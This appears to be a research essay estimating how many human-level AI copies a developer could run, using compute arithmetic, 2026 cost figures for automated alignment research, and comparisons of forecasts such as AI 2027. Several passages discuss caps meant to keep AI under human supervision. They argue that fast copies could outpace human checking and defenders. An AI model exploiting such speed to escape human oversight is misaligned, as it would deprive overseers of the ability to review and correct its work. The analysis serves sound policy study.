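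Ryan Greenblatt supposed that the first AI to match top experts would cost ten times as much per hour as the experts themselves. OpenAI was then spending about $5 billion a year on computing power, or $570,000 an hour. Tripling that every year for three years gives about $15 million an hour, enough to hire 50,000 human experts at $300 an hour or run 5,000 copies of the AI at ten times the price. Greenblatt multiplied the 5,000 by four, because copies can work nights and weekends, to get 20,000 human equivalents. He contrasted this with earlier estimates of tens or hundreds of millions.

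The number of tokens that companies already produce gives another reason to expect a modest start. Epoch AI puts the combined staff of the leading AI companies at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Working eight hours each, 10,000 people produce about 2.4 billion tokens of thought a day. OpenAI's inference chips alone produced about 8,000 times as many. If OpenAI used all those chips for research, the AI labour would amount to 10,000 researcher-equivalents once each AI token was worth about one eight-thousandth of a human one (*m* = 8,000). From there it would grow as the models improved, without a sudden jump to millions.

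This argument depends on whether a large amount of weak reasoning can replace a small amount of good reasoning. In software it often can, since a model can try many solutions and keep the one that passes the tests. In research quoted in METR's review, the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew over four orders of magnitude. Without an automatic check, common ways of choosing the best answer stopped helping after a few hundred attempts. Conceptual alignment research has hardly any automatic checks. If no quantity of mediocre thinking adds up to a good research idea, people would continue to do most of that work until a model could have such ideas itself. By then one of the model's tokens might be worth nearly as much as a human one, and the number of AI researchers would jump from almost none to millions.

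Even if the first copies are expensive to run, their price may fall quickly. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, came out about a year and a half after GPT-4. It was roughly as capable and about 100 times cheaper to use, an improvement of about 20 times a year. Greenblatt said he had picked this example because it was striking, but he expected efficiency to improve at least as fast once AI was speeding up the research. If the number of copies grew fiftyfold in a year, his 20,000 would become a million. When a reader asked how long the shortage would last, he said three months or less seemed plausible.

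A shortage of a few months would matter little under a cap that lasts several years, but this depends on what the cap permits. Research that makes a human-level model cheaper also allows more computing power to be used on each task for the same money, which, as Greenblatt pointed out, could produce systems well above human level. A government that wanted to keep ability flat might therefore restrict the research that would make copies plentiful.

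The government would also have to limit how much computing power each task could use, since a rule about training alone would not be enough. Ord gives a rule of thumb by which a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP but allowed 10,000 times the usual computing power per task could perform like one trained with 10²⁷. He adds that many current methods of using more computing power per task plateau before that point. A cap on ability therefore also sets a minimum number of copies, because limiting the computing power per task leaves more chips for other tasks.

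### Choosing a rate

With a cap on systems like today's language models, the rate for finished tasks is the best starting point for work like that tested by METR, which consists of software jobs that take a person hours and have a checkable result. Much empirical alignment research is like this, including writing code for experiments, running evaluations and analysing the results. A range of 0.1 to 1 H100-equivalents per copy allows for some failed attempts.

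The thinking-speed rate gives an upper limit on the number of workers. It suits jobs that models already do fluently, such as checking other systems' records for signs of misbehaviour, where a copy may need no more tokens than a person would. It does not suit research as a whole.

Estimates for conceptual research, and for the first months after a new human-level model appears, should use the thinking-speed rate with a large correction. A multiplier of 100 to 1,000 gives 2 to 18 H100-equivalents per copy. The number of useful copies could still be zero if the model can't do the work at all.

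The brain estimate is most useful when the AI's design is unknown. If human-level AI arrives decades from now and works quite differently from a language model, GPT-5's token counts won't help estimate the computing power it needs, but the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s doesn't depend on them. For language models, the brain estimate is more useful as a check on the other rates. A result of more than a few hundred H100-equivalents per copy, or less than a hundredth of one, is a reason to recheck the assumptions.

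## What AI researchers cost and how many already run in 2026

By 2026 AI companies were using agents for research and publishing some of the costs, so the per-copy rates can be checked against actual spending. Researchers working with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two prices for an hour of automated alignment research that year, $22 in April and $4 in August. Much of the gap comes from what each price includes.

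### Two prices for an hour of alignment research

The April price comes from an experiment that Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in alignment: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People may face the same problem if they have to supervise AI more able than themselves. The copies proposed ideas, wrote code, trained small models and shared their findings on a forum, and a server scored their results automatically. Together they worked 800 hours within five days. The project cost about $18,000 in computing and API calls, or $22 per agent-hour. (An API is the service through which customers' programs use a company's model, usually for a price per token.)

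The $22 covers the agents' reasoning and their training runs. The runs were small, since the two models had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters and each run took less than two hours. The price doesn't include the time staff spent building the test and making it hard to cheat.

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. Their best method scored 0.23 and the agents' best scored 0.97, on a scale where 0 means no better than the weak teacher and 1 means as good as a strong model trained on the correct answers. If both people worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours. At $150 an hour, the rate for human researchers in the August study, their time was worth $16,800, almost as much as the agents' whole bill. The agents cost about a seventh as much per hour but worked about seven times as many hours in total, and they reached their better score in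 less calendar time.

That score may overstate what the $18,000 bought. When the researchers tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it gained half a point, too little to distinguish from noise.

The August price comes from a larger study. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Each team had up to 48 hours, during which its agents repeatedly proposed a training method, trained a small model with it and received a score. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in API inference, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. The $4 excludes the cost of the chips that trained and tested the small models.

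The 28 people in the comparison had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not test and revise it. On the four failures where a valid human idea scored above zero, the agents took 8.6 hours on average to beat the best human idea. For a team of five agents, that is 43 agent-hours, or about $170 of reasoning. A single human idea cost up to $1,200. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had one attempt and the agents' result is the best of about 150 noisy scores.

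### Reasoning plus experiments

The full cost of an hour of automated research is the cost of the reasoning plus the cost of the experiments:

hourly cost = *i* + *g* × *p*

Here *i* is the price of an hour of inference, *g* is the number of GPU-hours of experiments an agent runs per hour, and *p* is the price of a GPU-hour.

For the August study, *i* is $4, and *g* can be estimated from the number of methods each team tried. A team had at most 5 × 48 = 240 agent-hours, and on most failures it tried between 150 and 220 methods. At 180 methods, each agent tried a new one about every 80 minutes, or 0.75 an hour. Each method needed about 30 minutes of training on one H200, which calculates as fast as an H100 but has more memory, and up to 30 minutes of evaluation. If the evaluation also used a whole chip, *g* was about 0.75. It would be higher for any team that stopped early.

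Companies' spending on computing gives a range for *p*. Anthropic's rent for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre works out at up to $5.70 per chip-hour. OpenAI's reported cloud spending in 2025 works out at $1.90, based on a fleet that averaged roughly 1 million H100-equivalents. At a middle value of $3, the experiments cost about $2.25 per agent-hour, and the full cost is about $6. The full cost would be $5.50 at a chip price of $2, and $8.50 at a chip price of $6.

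Wen and colleagues gave only a total for April. If reasoning cost $4 an hour in that study too, the other $18 would have paid for about 6 GPU-hours of experiments per agent-hour. This is a guess because the agents ran on an older model, but experiments could account for most of the difference between $4 and $22.

People need experiments too, so a fair comparison adds the same experiments to the human wage.

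| GPU-hours of experiments per hour of research | AI, full hourly cost | Human, full hourly cost | Human cost ÷ AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (August study) | $6 | $152 | 24 |
| 6 (April study, if reasoning cost $4) | $22 | $168 | 8 |
| 50 | $154 | $300 | 2 |
| 1,000 | $3,004 | $3,150 | 1.05 |

The saving from AI labour shrinks as experiments take up more of the budget. When each hour of research uses 1,000 GPU-hours, the researcher's wage hardly affects the total cost, and a better researcher helps mainly by choosing fewer and better experiments.

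Both studies used mostly small models, so their costs are at the low end. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only after a model has worked as an agent for days, and that researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested just over 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and each test required training and auditing a frontier model instead of one that fits on a single chip.

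Experiments also reduce the number of copies that a fixed stock of chips can support. In the worked example at the start, alignment had 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 10,000 copies at 2 each. If the same chips also ran the experiments, the August rate of 0.75 GPU-hours per hour of research would cut the number to about 7,300, and the April guess of 6 would cut it to 2,500. At a rate of 50, about 385 copies could run.

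### What the prices imply for the per-copy rate

At $3 per chip-hour, $4 of inference buys 1.3 H100-equivalents for an hour. At the thinking-speed estimate of 0.018 H100-equivalents, an hour would cost about 5 cents, roughly 70 times too low for these agents. At 1 million tokens per human hour, or 0.6 H100-equivalents, it would cost $1.80, and at the brain estimate about $12. Real spending therefore lies between the task-based rates and the brain estimate.

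An API price includes the company's profit and the cost of idle chips, so $4 an hour probably paid for less than 1.3 H100-equivalents of computing. But the agents were not reasoning all the time. Training and evaluation took 30 to 60 minutes of each 80-minute cycle, which left 20 to 50 minutes for reading, planning and writing code. If all the reasoning happened in those minutes, an hour of continuous reasoning cost between $6 and $16, or 2 to 5 H100-equivalents at API prices.

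If the chips cost half the API price, continuous work would take 1 to 2.7 H100-equivalents. That is somewhat above the 0.1 to 1 suggested for empirical alignment work, and it includes the worked example's rate of 2. For agents like those of 2026, the top of the suggested range seems a better starting point than the middle.

### How many agents OpenAI and Anthropic run

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. For someone paid $150 an hour, $600 is half a day's wages and $7,000 is nearly six days'. OpenAI counts everyone in the research organisation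 as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and its figures cover most, but not all, of its agent use.

These numbers also give a minimum average cost for an agent-hour at OpenAI. The lowest average daily spending consistent with the published figures is $940 per researcher, which assumes that the top tenth spent exactly $7,000 a day, the next 40 per cent spent exactly $600 and everyone else spent nothing. Dividing $940 by 3.1 workdays, or about 25 agent-hours, gives $38 an hour, provided both figures cover the same people and days. That is more than nine times the $4 in the August study, so $4 an hour is not a safe figure for all AI research. At $3 per chip-hour, $38 would pay for about 13 H100-equivalents. OpenAI's agents may have used more expensive models, read much longer records, or started helpers whose running time is not counted in the 3.1 workdays.

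Anthropic instead counted the agents running at any one time. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a report on the company's September post about measuring the pace of AI development, gives about 30,000 on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives over 30,000, all doing research and engineering. At $4 an hour per agent, inference for 30,000 agents would cost about $1 billion a year and use the equivalent of around 40,000 H100s, a few per cent of Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025. At $38 an hour, it would cost $10 billion a year and use about 380,000, nearly a third of that fleet.

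The two companies' counts can't measure the same thing. Each week, 30,000 agents running day and night supply 126,000 agent-workweeks of 40 hours. If we assume for illustration that Anthropic has 2,000 people doing research and engineering, that is 63 agent-workweeks for every human one, about 20 times OpenAI's ratio. Anthropic may well use more agents per person, but most of a twentyfold difference probably comes from how the companies count.

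### Why a running agent is not a researcher-equivalent

A figure like 3.1 agent-workdays is worth much less than three additional researchers for each person, for several reasons, although it may sound like that many, as Jungco (2026) remarks in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*.

Agents probably spend much of their time waiting for experiments, other agents or people. Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions in August, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* attributes them to research and engineering agents. Thirty thousand agents running throughout the month would total about 22 million agent-hours, so each would have made about 45 decisions an hour, or one every 80 seconds. An agent that is writing code or reading files can take several steps a minute.

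An agent can hand parts of its task to sub-agents, and it still counts as running even if it has nothing to do while they work. Anthropic's monitoring figures also suggest that many of its jobs are very short. Its system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, about one or two in every 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If these come from the same agents as the billion decisions, a typical transcript has only two to five decisions. Some of these transcripts may be pieces of longer runs, but 30,000 agents running at once are not necessarily pursuing 30,000 separate lines of research.

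People still direct much of the work. At OpenAI, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention in the six months to July. According to Anthropic's post, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, which in the definition quoted by Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. In roughly another 64 per cent, Claude does large parts of the work under close human direction. Claude does none of the work unsupervised. If a researcher whose time costs $150 an hour spends one hour supervising every 40 agent-hours, that adds $3.75 to the cost of each agent-hour, about the price of the inference in the August study.

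Many of the tasks are also easy, or are tasks that nobody would have done by hand. OpenAI reports growth in monitoring runs and in technical help, while high-level planning remains a very small fraction of what its agents write. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds a full workday to the count, though a person might have looked at the run only twice. Code output can also overstate the work done. Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before but, according to The Decoder, said this almost certainly overstated the true gain in productivity. Human code review had become the new bottleneck.

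Agents often repeat each other's work too. In the April study, nine agents that chose their own directions soon converged on a few, such as having a model train on its own answers. In August, 98 per cent of the methods proposed for sycophancy used a single approach. Ten agents trying variants of one idea are more likely to make it work than one agent is, but together they still explore only one idea.

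Spending is no better than a head count as a measure of labour. A company that runs its own models internally uses up chip time, and perhaps loses the income those chips could have earned from customers, instead of paying the API price. A researcher who uses $7,000 of tokens a day may be getting twelve times as much done with agents as the median researcher, or may just be running the most expensive model on very long documents.

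### Discounting a raw agent count

A count of running agents becomes a rough number of researcher-equivalents in four steps. Multiply it by 4.2 if the agents run day and night all week. Then multiply by *u*, the share of running time in which an agent is working, not waiting, and by *k*, the share of that work that succeeds and does not duplicate other work. Multiply by *v*, the hours of a skilled researcher's time that one hour of useful agent work replaces. Finally, subtract *S*, the labour that people spend directing and checking the agents:

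researcher-equivalents = agents × 4.2 × *u* × *k* × *v* − *S*

The values below are guesses, but the evidence above constrains some of them. If a busy agent makes a decision every 20 seconds, an average of one every 80 seconds gives *u* = 0.25. To allow for repetition and easy tasks, the example assumes that half of the work is useful and that each useful hour counts as 0.3 researcher-hours. Copies that work faster than people would raise *v*. For *S*, the example assumes that 2,000 people each spend a quarter of their time on supervision.

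| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once at Anthropic | | 30,000 |
| Convert to 40-hour weeks | × 4.2 | 126,000 |
| Remove waiting time (*u*) | × 0.25 | 31,500 |
| Remove failed and duplicated work (*k*) | × 0.5 | 15,750 |
| Convert to researcher-hours (*v*) | × 0.3 | about 4,700 |
| Subtract supervision (*S*) | − 500 | about 4,200 |

On these values, 30,000 running agents add about as much labour as 4,200 skilled researchers, or one for every seven agents. Other defensible values give very different answers. With *u* = 0.1, *k* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.1, the agents do the work of about 380 researchers, which is less labour than it takes to supervise them. With *u* = 0.5, *k* = 0.8 and *v* = 1, they do the work of about 50,000.

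The conversion factors should come from the same company as the count. OpenAI already reports eight-hour workdays, so its figure does not need the factor of 4.2. Applying the other factors to its 3.1 agent-workdays gives only 0.1 researcher-equivalents per person, or 0.5 if OpenAI's running time already excludes waiting, before subtracting the quarter of each person's time spent on supervision. That seems too low for agents that cost at least $38 an hour and that OpenAI believes are meaningfully speeding up its research. OpenAI's agents probably spend much more of each hour working than Anthropic's do.

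The pace of research provides a separate check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, found in November that the company was developing AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's range as about 1.3 to 3 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

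Converting a twofold speed-up into an amount of labour requires a further assumption. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guessed that AI progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. For 2,000 people, that means adding the labour of 8,000 more, roughly twice the 4,200 from the discounted count. Extra agents working in parallel contribute less than faster people, which would raise the number needed, while causes other than AI labour would lower it. The two estimates are closer than one should expect, given how many of the inputs are guesses.

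Anthropic had earlier estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it observed. Staff had put their own gain at about fourfold, so Redwood Research took this to mean around fortyfold and was very sceptical. For 2,000 people, a fortyfold gain equals the labour of 78,000 additional researchers, or more than 60 per cent of the agent-workweeks on Anthropic's main platform. Agents that make a decision every 80 seconds could supply that much only if each hour they worked replaced several hours of a skilled person's time.

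## How fast the copies work compared with people

A fixed stock of chips can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones. Planned Obsolescence's *Continuous doesn't mean slow* assumes that the number of copies falls in proportion to their speed. A company that could run 10 million copies at human speed could instead run 1 million at ten times human speed, or 100,000 at a hundred times. On real chips, the number of copies falls much more than proportionally at high speeds.

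### Why faster copies mean fewer copies

Since a batch shares the reading of the parameters but not of the KV caches, the speed of each copy is

tokens per second = *B* ÷ (*W* + *n* × *k*)

where *B* is the memory bandwidth, *W* the size of the parameters, *n* the number of copies in the batch and *k* the size of one copy's cache. Removing copies from the batch speeds up those that remain, up to a point. When the caches are much smaller than the parameters, the chip spends nearly all its time reading parameters, and removing more copies hardly changes the speed.

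To go faster than that, the operator has to spread the model across several chips, which read their parts at the same time. These chips must exchange intermediate results for every token, and beyond some number of chips the exchange adds more time than the parallel reading saves. At the slow end, the limit is memory, because once the caches no longer fit in the chips' fast memory, the chips must use slower memory and every copy slows down.

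### The calculation behind *AI 2027*

Dean calculated both extremes for 1,000 inference chips of a kind he expected in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. The model is the 10-trillion-parameter one from the earlier batching example, which takes up 5 terabytes.

In the slow setting, every chip holds its own model and serves 440 copies. The chip reads 16 terabytes of parameters and caches at each step, so at 720 terabytes a second, each copy writes 720 ÷ 16 = 45 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies.

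In the fast setting, Dean spreads each model over ten chips and runs only ten copies on it. Each step reads about 5.3 terabytes, and the ten chips together read 7,200 terabytes a second, so each copy writes about 1,350 tokens a second. The 1,000 chips hold 100 models and run 1,000 copies.

The slow setting produces 19.8 million tokens a second in total, and the fast one 1.35 million, about 15 times less. Each copy in the fast setting runs 30 times faster, but there are 440 times fewer copies.

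The small batch causes the whole loss of output. If each group of ten chips served 440 copies, the same formula would give 44,000 copies at 450 tokens a second with no loss. This assumes that the links between chips never cause a delay, as Dean also assumed for the fast setting. He didn't fully model these delays but was fairly confident that they would not change the results much.

The slow setting's token rate is probably too high, because the calculation accounts for memory but not arithmetic. At two FLOP per parameter, 19.8 million tokens a second would take 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The 1,000 chips have the computing power of 100,000 H100s, which could do about that much with 4-bit numbers only if they were never idle. At 30 per cent utilisation, the top of the range Epoch AI assumed for OpenAI, the slow setting would produce about 6 million tokens a second. The loss from running fast would then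 be a little over fourfold.

The example also assumes that each copy has a short context of 20,000 tokens and a cache of 25 gigabytes. For a model with the dimensions Dean gives, an uncompressed cache would be about ten times larger, so he must be assuming heavy compression. Even with that compression, a research agent with 200,000 tokens of code and results in its context would need 250 gigabytes. One chip could then serve only 44 copies, and the slow setting would produce about twice as much as the fast one.

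Companies can also pay for more speed by using different hardware. Cerebras makes a chip the size of a silicon wafer that has 5,800 times the memory bandwidth of an H100 but only 44 gigabytes of memory, about half as much as an H100. By Dean's figures, each chip costs $2 million to $3 million. Holding the 10-trillion-parameter model would take about 114 of these chips, which would cost $230 million to $340 million, not counting the chips needed for the copies' caches.

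### The settings chosen for 2027

Dean guessed that a leading company would fall between the two extremes, valuing copies and speed about equally. His settings for 2027 use 6 per cent of that company's computing power.

| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Multiple of human thinking speed | Ability of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 17 | Superhuman at coding |
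| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 22 | Superhuman at coding |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 27 | Superhuman at AI research |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 32 | Superintelligent |

The multiples use Dean's assumption that people think at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, a second. Epoch AI's slower estimate of 380 words a minute would make every multiple about 1.6 times as high.

The formula reproduces the first-quarter setting. The company has 4,000 of the chips, and if each model runs on four of them and serves 300 copies, each step reads 12.5 terabytes and each copy writes 230 tokens a second. Each copy runs five times as fast as in the slow setting, and total output per chip is only 13 per cent lower. If the links between chips are good enough, running at a moderate speed reduces total output very little.

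Other numbers from the same project don't match the table. Dean's summary gives 1 million copies at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, about 2.6 times the total output in the fourth-quarter row. The scenario, *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, has 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed in March and 300,000 at 50 times in September. Its total output is close to the table's, but it has fewer, faster copies. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said the team did much of the computing forecast early and then carried it into the scenario, which may explain some of the mismatch.

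Only the figures for the first half of 2027 suit a human-level cap. By September each copy in the scenario is better at AI research than any person, even when it runs at human speed. The model also shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion by the fourth quarter because the AI systems rapidly improve their own algorithms, which is the kind of progress a cap would aim to prevent. Even the early figures fit a cap imperfectly, because the models of early 2027 already write code better than the best people, though their judgement about which research to do is still weaker than that of the best human researchers.

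### From tokens a second to working speed

A copy that writes 17 times as fast as a person thinks does not necessarily work 17 times as fast. At 230 tokens a second, a copy writes 828,000 tokens an hour. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do an hour of a programmer's work, so a copy that used as many would work at between 0.8 and 8 times human speed.

| Setting | Tokens a second per copy | Multiple of human thinking speed | Multiple of human working speed, at GPT-5's token use |
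|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's slow setting | 45 | 3.4 | 0.2–1.6 |
| Dean's assumption for OpenAI's internal use in 2024 | 100 | 7.5 | 0.4–3.6 |
| First quarter of 2027 | 230 | 17 | 0.8–8 |
| Dean's fast setting | 1,350 | 101 | 5–49 |

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported their agents' running time, spending and decisions, none of which gives a writing speed. The time agents took to finish real work allows an indirect comparison with people, and it shows a much smaller advantage. In both Anthropic studies described earlier, the agents did more than the people they were compared with but did not finish anywhere close to 17 times sooner, partly because they spent much of the time waiting for experiments.

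### Counting each advantage once

Copies could have several advantages over people, but multiplying them all together overstates how much work the copies can do. Suppose a company's chips can run 1,000 copies at human speed, and each copy works three times as many hours as a person and is twice as motivated. Together they do the work of at most 6,000 people. Making each copy think ten times as fast doesn't raise the total to 60,000, because the same chips could then run at most 100 copies.

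The factor of 3 for hours applies only to counts that assign each copy one person's working day, so it does not apply to Epoch AI's digital workers. OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 agent-workdays to each human workday also measures hours. The investor Tunguz interprets it as one engineer supervising three shifts of machine time, with no improvement in the thinking.

The factor of 2 for motivation is reasonable if the per-copy rate was estimated from thinking speed, because that estimate compares a copy with someone who thinks steadily for eight hours, which few people manage. An estimate based on finished tasks uses the hours real programmers took, including time lost to distraction, so applying the factor there would count distraction twice.

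Running the copies 10 times faster doesn't increase total labour, since the same chips can run at most 100 copies at that speed. Planned Obsolescence mentions faster thinking as an advantage on top of tens of millions of copies, but explains in a footnote that the faster copies would replace most of the slower ones.

The labour from a stock of chips is the number of copies, times their working speed, times the hours factor. For the first quarter of 2027, 300,000 copies working at 0.8 to 8 times human speed, with an hours factor of 3, would do the work of roughly 750,000 to 7.5 million people working eight-hour days, if the models use tokens as GPT-5 did. The number of copies and their speed must come from the same setting, because combining the number from Dean's slow setting with the speed from his fast one would overstate the total thirtyfold.

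Speed still matters for a long chain of dependent steps, which extra copies cannot shorten. A reader's comment on a Redwood Research post distinguishes "serial labor acceleration", where each worker is faster, from "parallel labor acceleration", where there are more workers. The scenario's figures for March 2027 include both. Its 200,000 copies equal 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, or 1.5 million at normal speed, but they make algorithmic progress only four times faster.

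### Experiments that cannot be hurried

Thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner. If *w* is the share of a project's time that goes on waiting, and *s* is how many times faster the remaining work becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *s*)

If people spend 30 per cent of their working time waiting, and a copy waits just as long but thinks 30 times faster, the copy works 1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 ÷ 30), or about 3.1, times as fast as a person. Infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 3.3.

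| Share of time spent waiting | 10 times faster thinking | 30 times | 50 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 12 | 14 | 20 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. They considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which would give it 900 times the labour. Most of the five said the main constraint would be how long experiments take to run, and their estimates of overall progress ranged from 2 to 20 times as fast. If speed alone caused the gain, the formula would put the share of time spent waiting at about 48 per cent for the low estimate and 2 per cent for the high one. The sample was small and came from the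 interviewers' own contacts, so the range mostly shows how far informed people disagree.

The agents in Anthropic's August study spent 30 to 60 minutes of every 80-minute cycle on training and evaluation. If they had thought 30 times faster, each cycle would still have taken about 32 to 61 minutes, a speedup of 1.3 to 2.5 times. Frontier models need longer tests, which would make the speedup smaller.

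Davidson, in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, called slow and expensive experiments the strongest objection to a large speed-up, though not a decisive one. He argued that abundant AI labour could shorten the waiting. Copies could find subtle mistakes before an experiment starts, watch it constantly and stop it once the answer is clear, and spend longer analysing the results. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need few large experiments. Several of Forethought's interviewees agreed that small experiments would speed up most, since most of the time goes into writing the code. But one warned that some techniques work only at large scale. For example, training on human feedback may not improve GPT-2 even though it improves GPT-3.

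Waiting limits how fast one project can go, but a copy can work on a second project while the first is training. The number of projects then depends on how many chips are left for experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a company short of computing power for experiments should run no AI researchers unless their ideas are better than those of its best people, because every chip that runs a copy is unavailable for experiments. That would be a serious problem for plans that cap AI at human level, where the copies' ideas are by design no better.

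The objection is strongest for large-scale capability research, where people already have more ideas than they can test. It is weaker for the kind of alignment work in the August study, where an agent used less than one GPU-hour of experiments per hour of its own work. The copies in that study also wrote the code and ran the tests, which would otherwise have taken scarce human time. The objection mostly doesn't apply to conceptual research, which needs hardly any experiments.

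Checking by people also delays the work. In *AI 2027*, people need several days to double-check what the AI does in one day, even in the spring of 2027. Older AI systems help, but they are less capable than the system they check. Under a cap meant to keep the results trustworthy, this delay could easily be longer than the wait for experiments, and faster copies would only add to the work waiting to be checked.

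### Does a cap on ability also limit speed?

Suppose a system thinks 50 times faster than a person but is no better than a skilled researcher at any single step. Whether it still counts as human-level depends on what the cap is meant to prevent.

One view is that a human-level AI remains human-level when it runs faster, because ability is separate from quantity. Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, and treats the number of copies that available chips can run as a separate question. Planned Obsolescence defines expert level by the quality of each step, requiring one pass through the model to be as useful as a tenth of a second of an expert's thought. Under either definition, running the same model on faster chips doesn't change its ability. METR's finding that agents'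 scores level off as they use more tokens also supports this view, since a faster agent would reach the same limit sooner.

The other answer is that a system's ability includes what it can do before anyone reacts. A copy that thinks 50 times faster than a person does a working year of thought in about a week, or less if it also runs at night. In a negotiation, a cyberattack or a race to publish, it could do what no person could do in the same time. Even the less capable models in *AI 2027* can search for weaknesses in computer systems faster than defenders can respond. *Keep the Future Human* would limit running speed as well as training, presumably for this reason. If the cap is meant to keep people able to supervise the AI, a system that produces several weeks of work overnight defeats that purpose, even if the work itself is ordinary.

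For research under a cap, I think the second answer is the better guide, because limiting the copies' speed slows projects only a little and frees chips to run more copies. If waiting takes up 30 per cent of a project done at human speed, copies working 10 times as fast as people finish it 2.7 times as fast, compared with 3.2 times for copies working 50 times as fast. The limit matters more for conceptual work, where waiting might take up only 5 per cent and the gain falls from about 14 times to 7. But people have to check that work by reading and arguing about it, and they would struggle to keep up with even the slower copies.

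## Published forecasts compared on the same assumptions

Since 2022 several people have forecast how many human-level AIs the first developer could run, and their answers range from under 10,000 to several billion. Most of them use the basic formula, dividing the computing power of a training run by the amount one copy needs. They assume different years, model sizes and definitions of one person's work, so their headline numbers can't be compared until they are converted to the same units.

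### Forecasts based on the training run

Karnofsky made the earliest of these estimates in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), to show that AI no more able than people could be dangerous through numbers alone. He took his inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates what human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain. For an AI that arrives around 2036, he assumed 10³⁰ FLOP to train it and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run one copy:

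10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years.

The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each on the computing power that trained the model. Karnofsky compared this with the world's working-age population, of which it is 5 to 10 per cent. He assumed that each copy needs a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With her estimate, the developer could run about 30 million copies for a year.

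The 300 million years are a total amount of work, and the calculation doesn't specify how long the chips would take to do it. If the training run lasted 100 days, the same chips could run about 1.2 billion copies at once and finish the work in 100 days.

Davidson's 2023 calculation for Planned Obsolescence starts from a real model, GPT-4. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which means the chips did about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. To get the size of the model, he used a rule of thumb from training research, that a model should see about 20 tokens of text for every parameter. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with *N* parameters needs 6 × *N* × 20*N* FLOP. Setting this equal to 3 × 10²⁵ gives 500 billion parameters, and about 10¹² FLOP to write a token. The number of copies follows:

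3 × 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹² = 3 million tokens a second

3 million ÷ 10 tokens a second per copy = 300,000 copies.

In an interview, Davidson put the pace at 10 words a second, or about 13 tokens, which would give 225,000 copies. For later models, he assumed that each generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training text. Training then takes 100 times as much computation and each token takes 10 times as much, so the number of copies rises tenfold per generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6. Planned Obsolescence summarizes the argument as saying that a company could multiply its workforce by 100,000, which would mean 30 million workers for a company with 300 staff.

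The size of the model cancels out of this kind of calculation. If *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, *T* the length of the run in seconds and *v* the number of tokens a second that one copy needs, then

copies = (6 × *N* × *D* ÷ *T*) ÷ (2 × *N* × *v*) = 3*D* ÷ (*T* × *v*)

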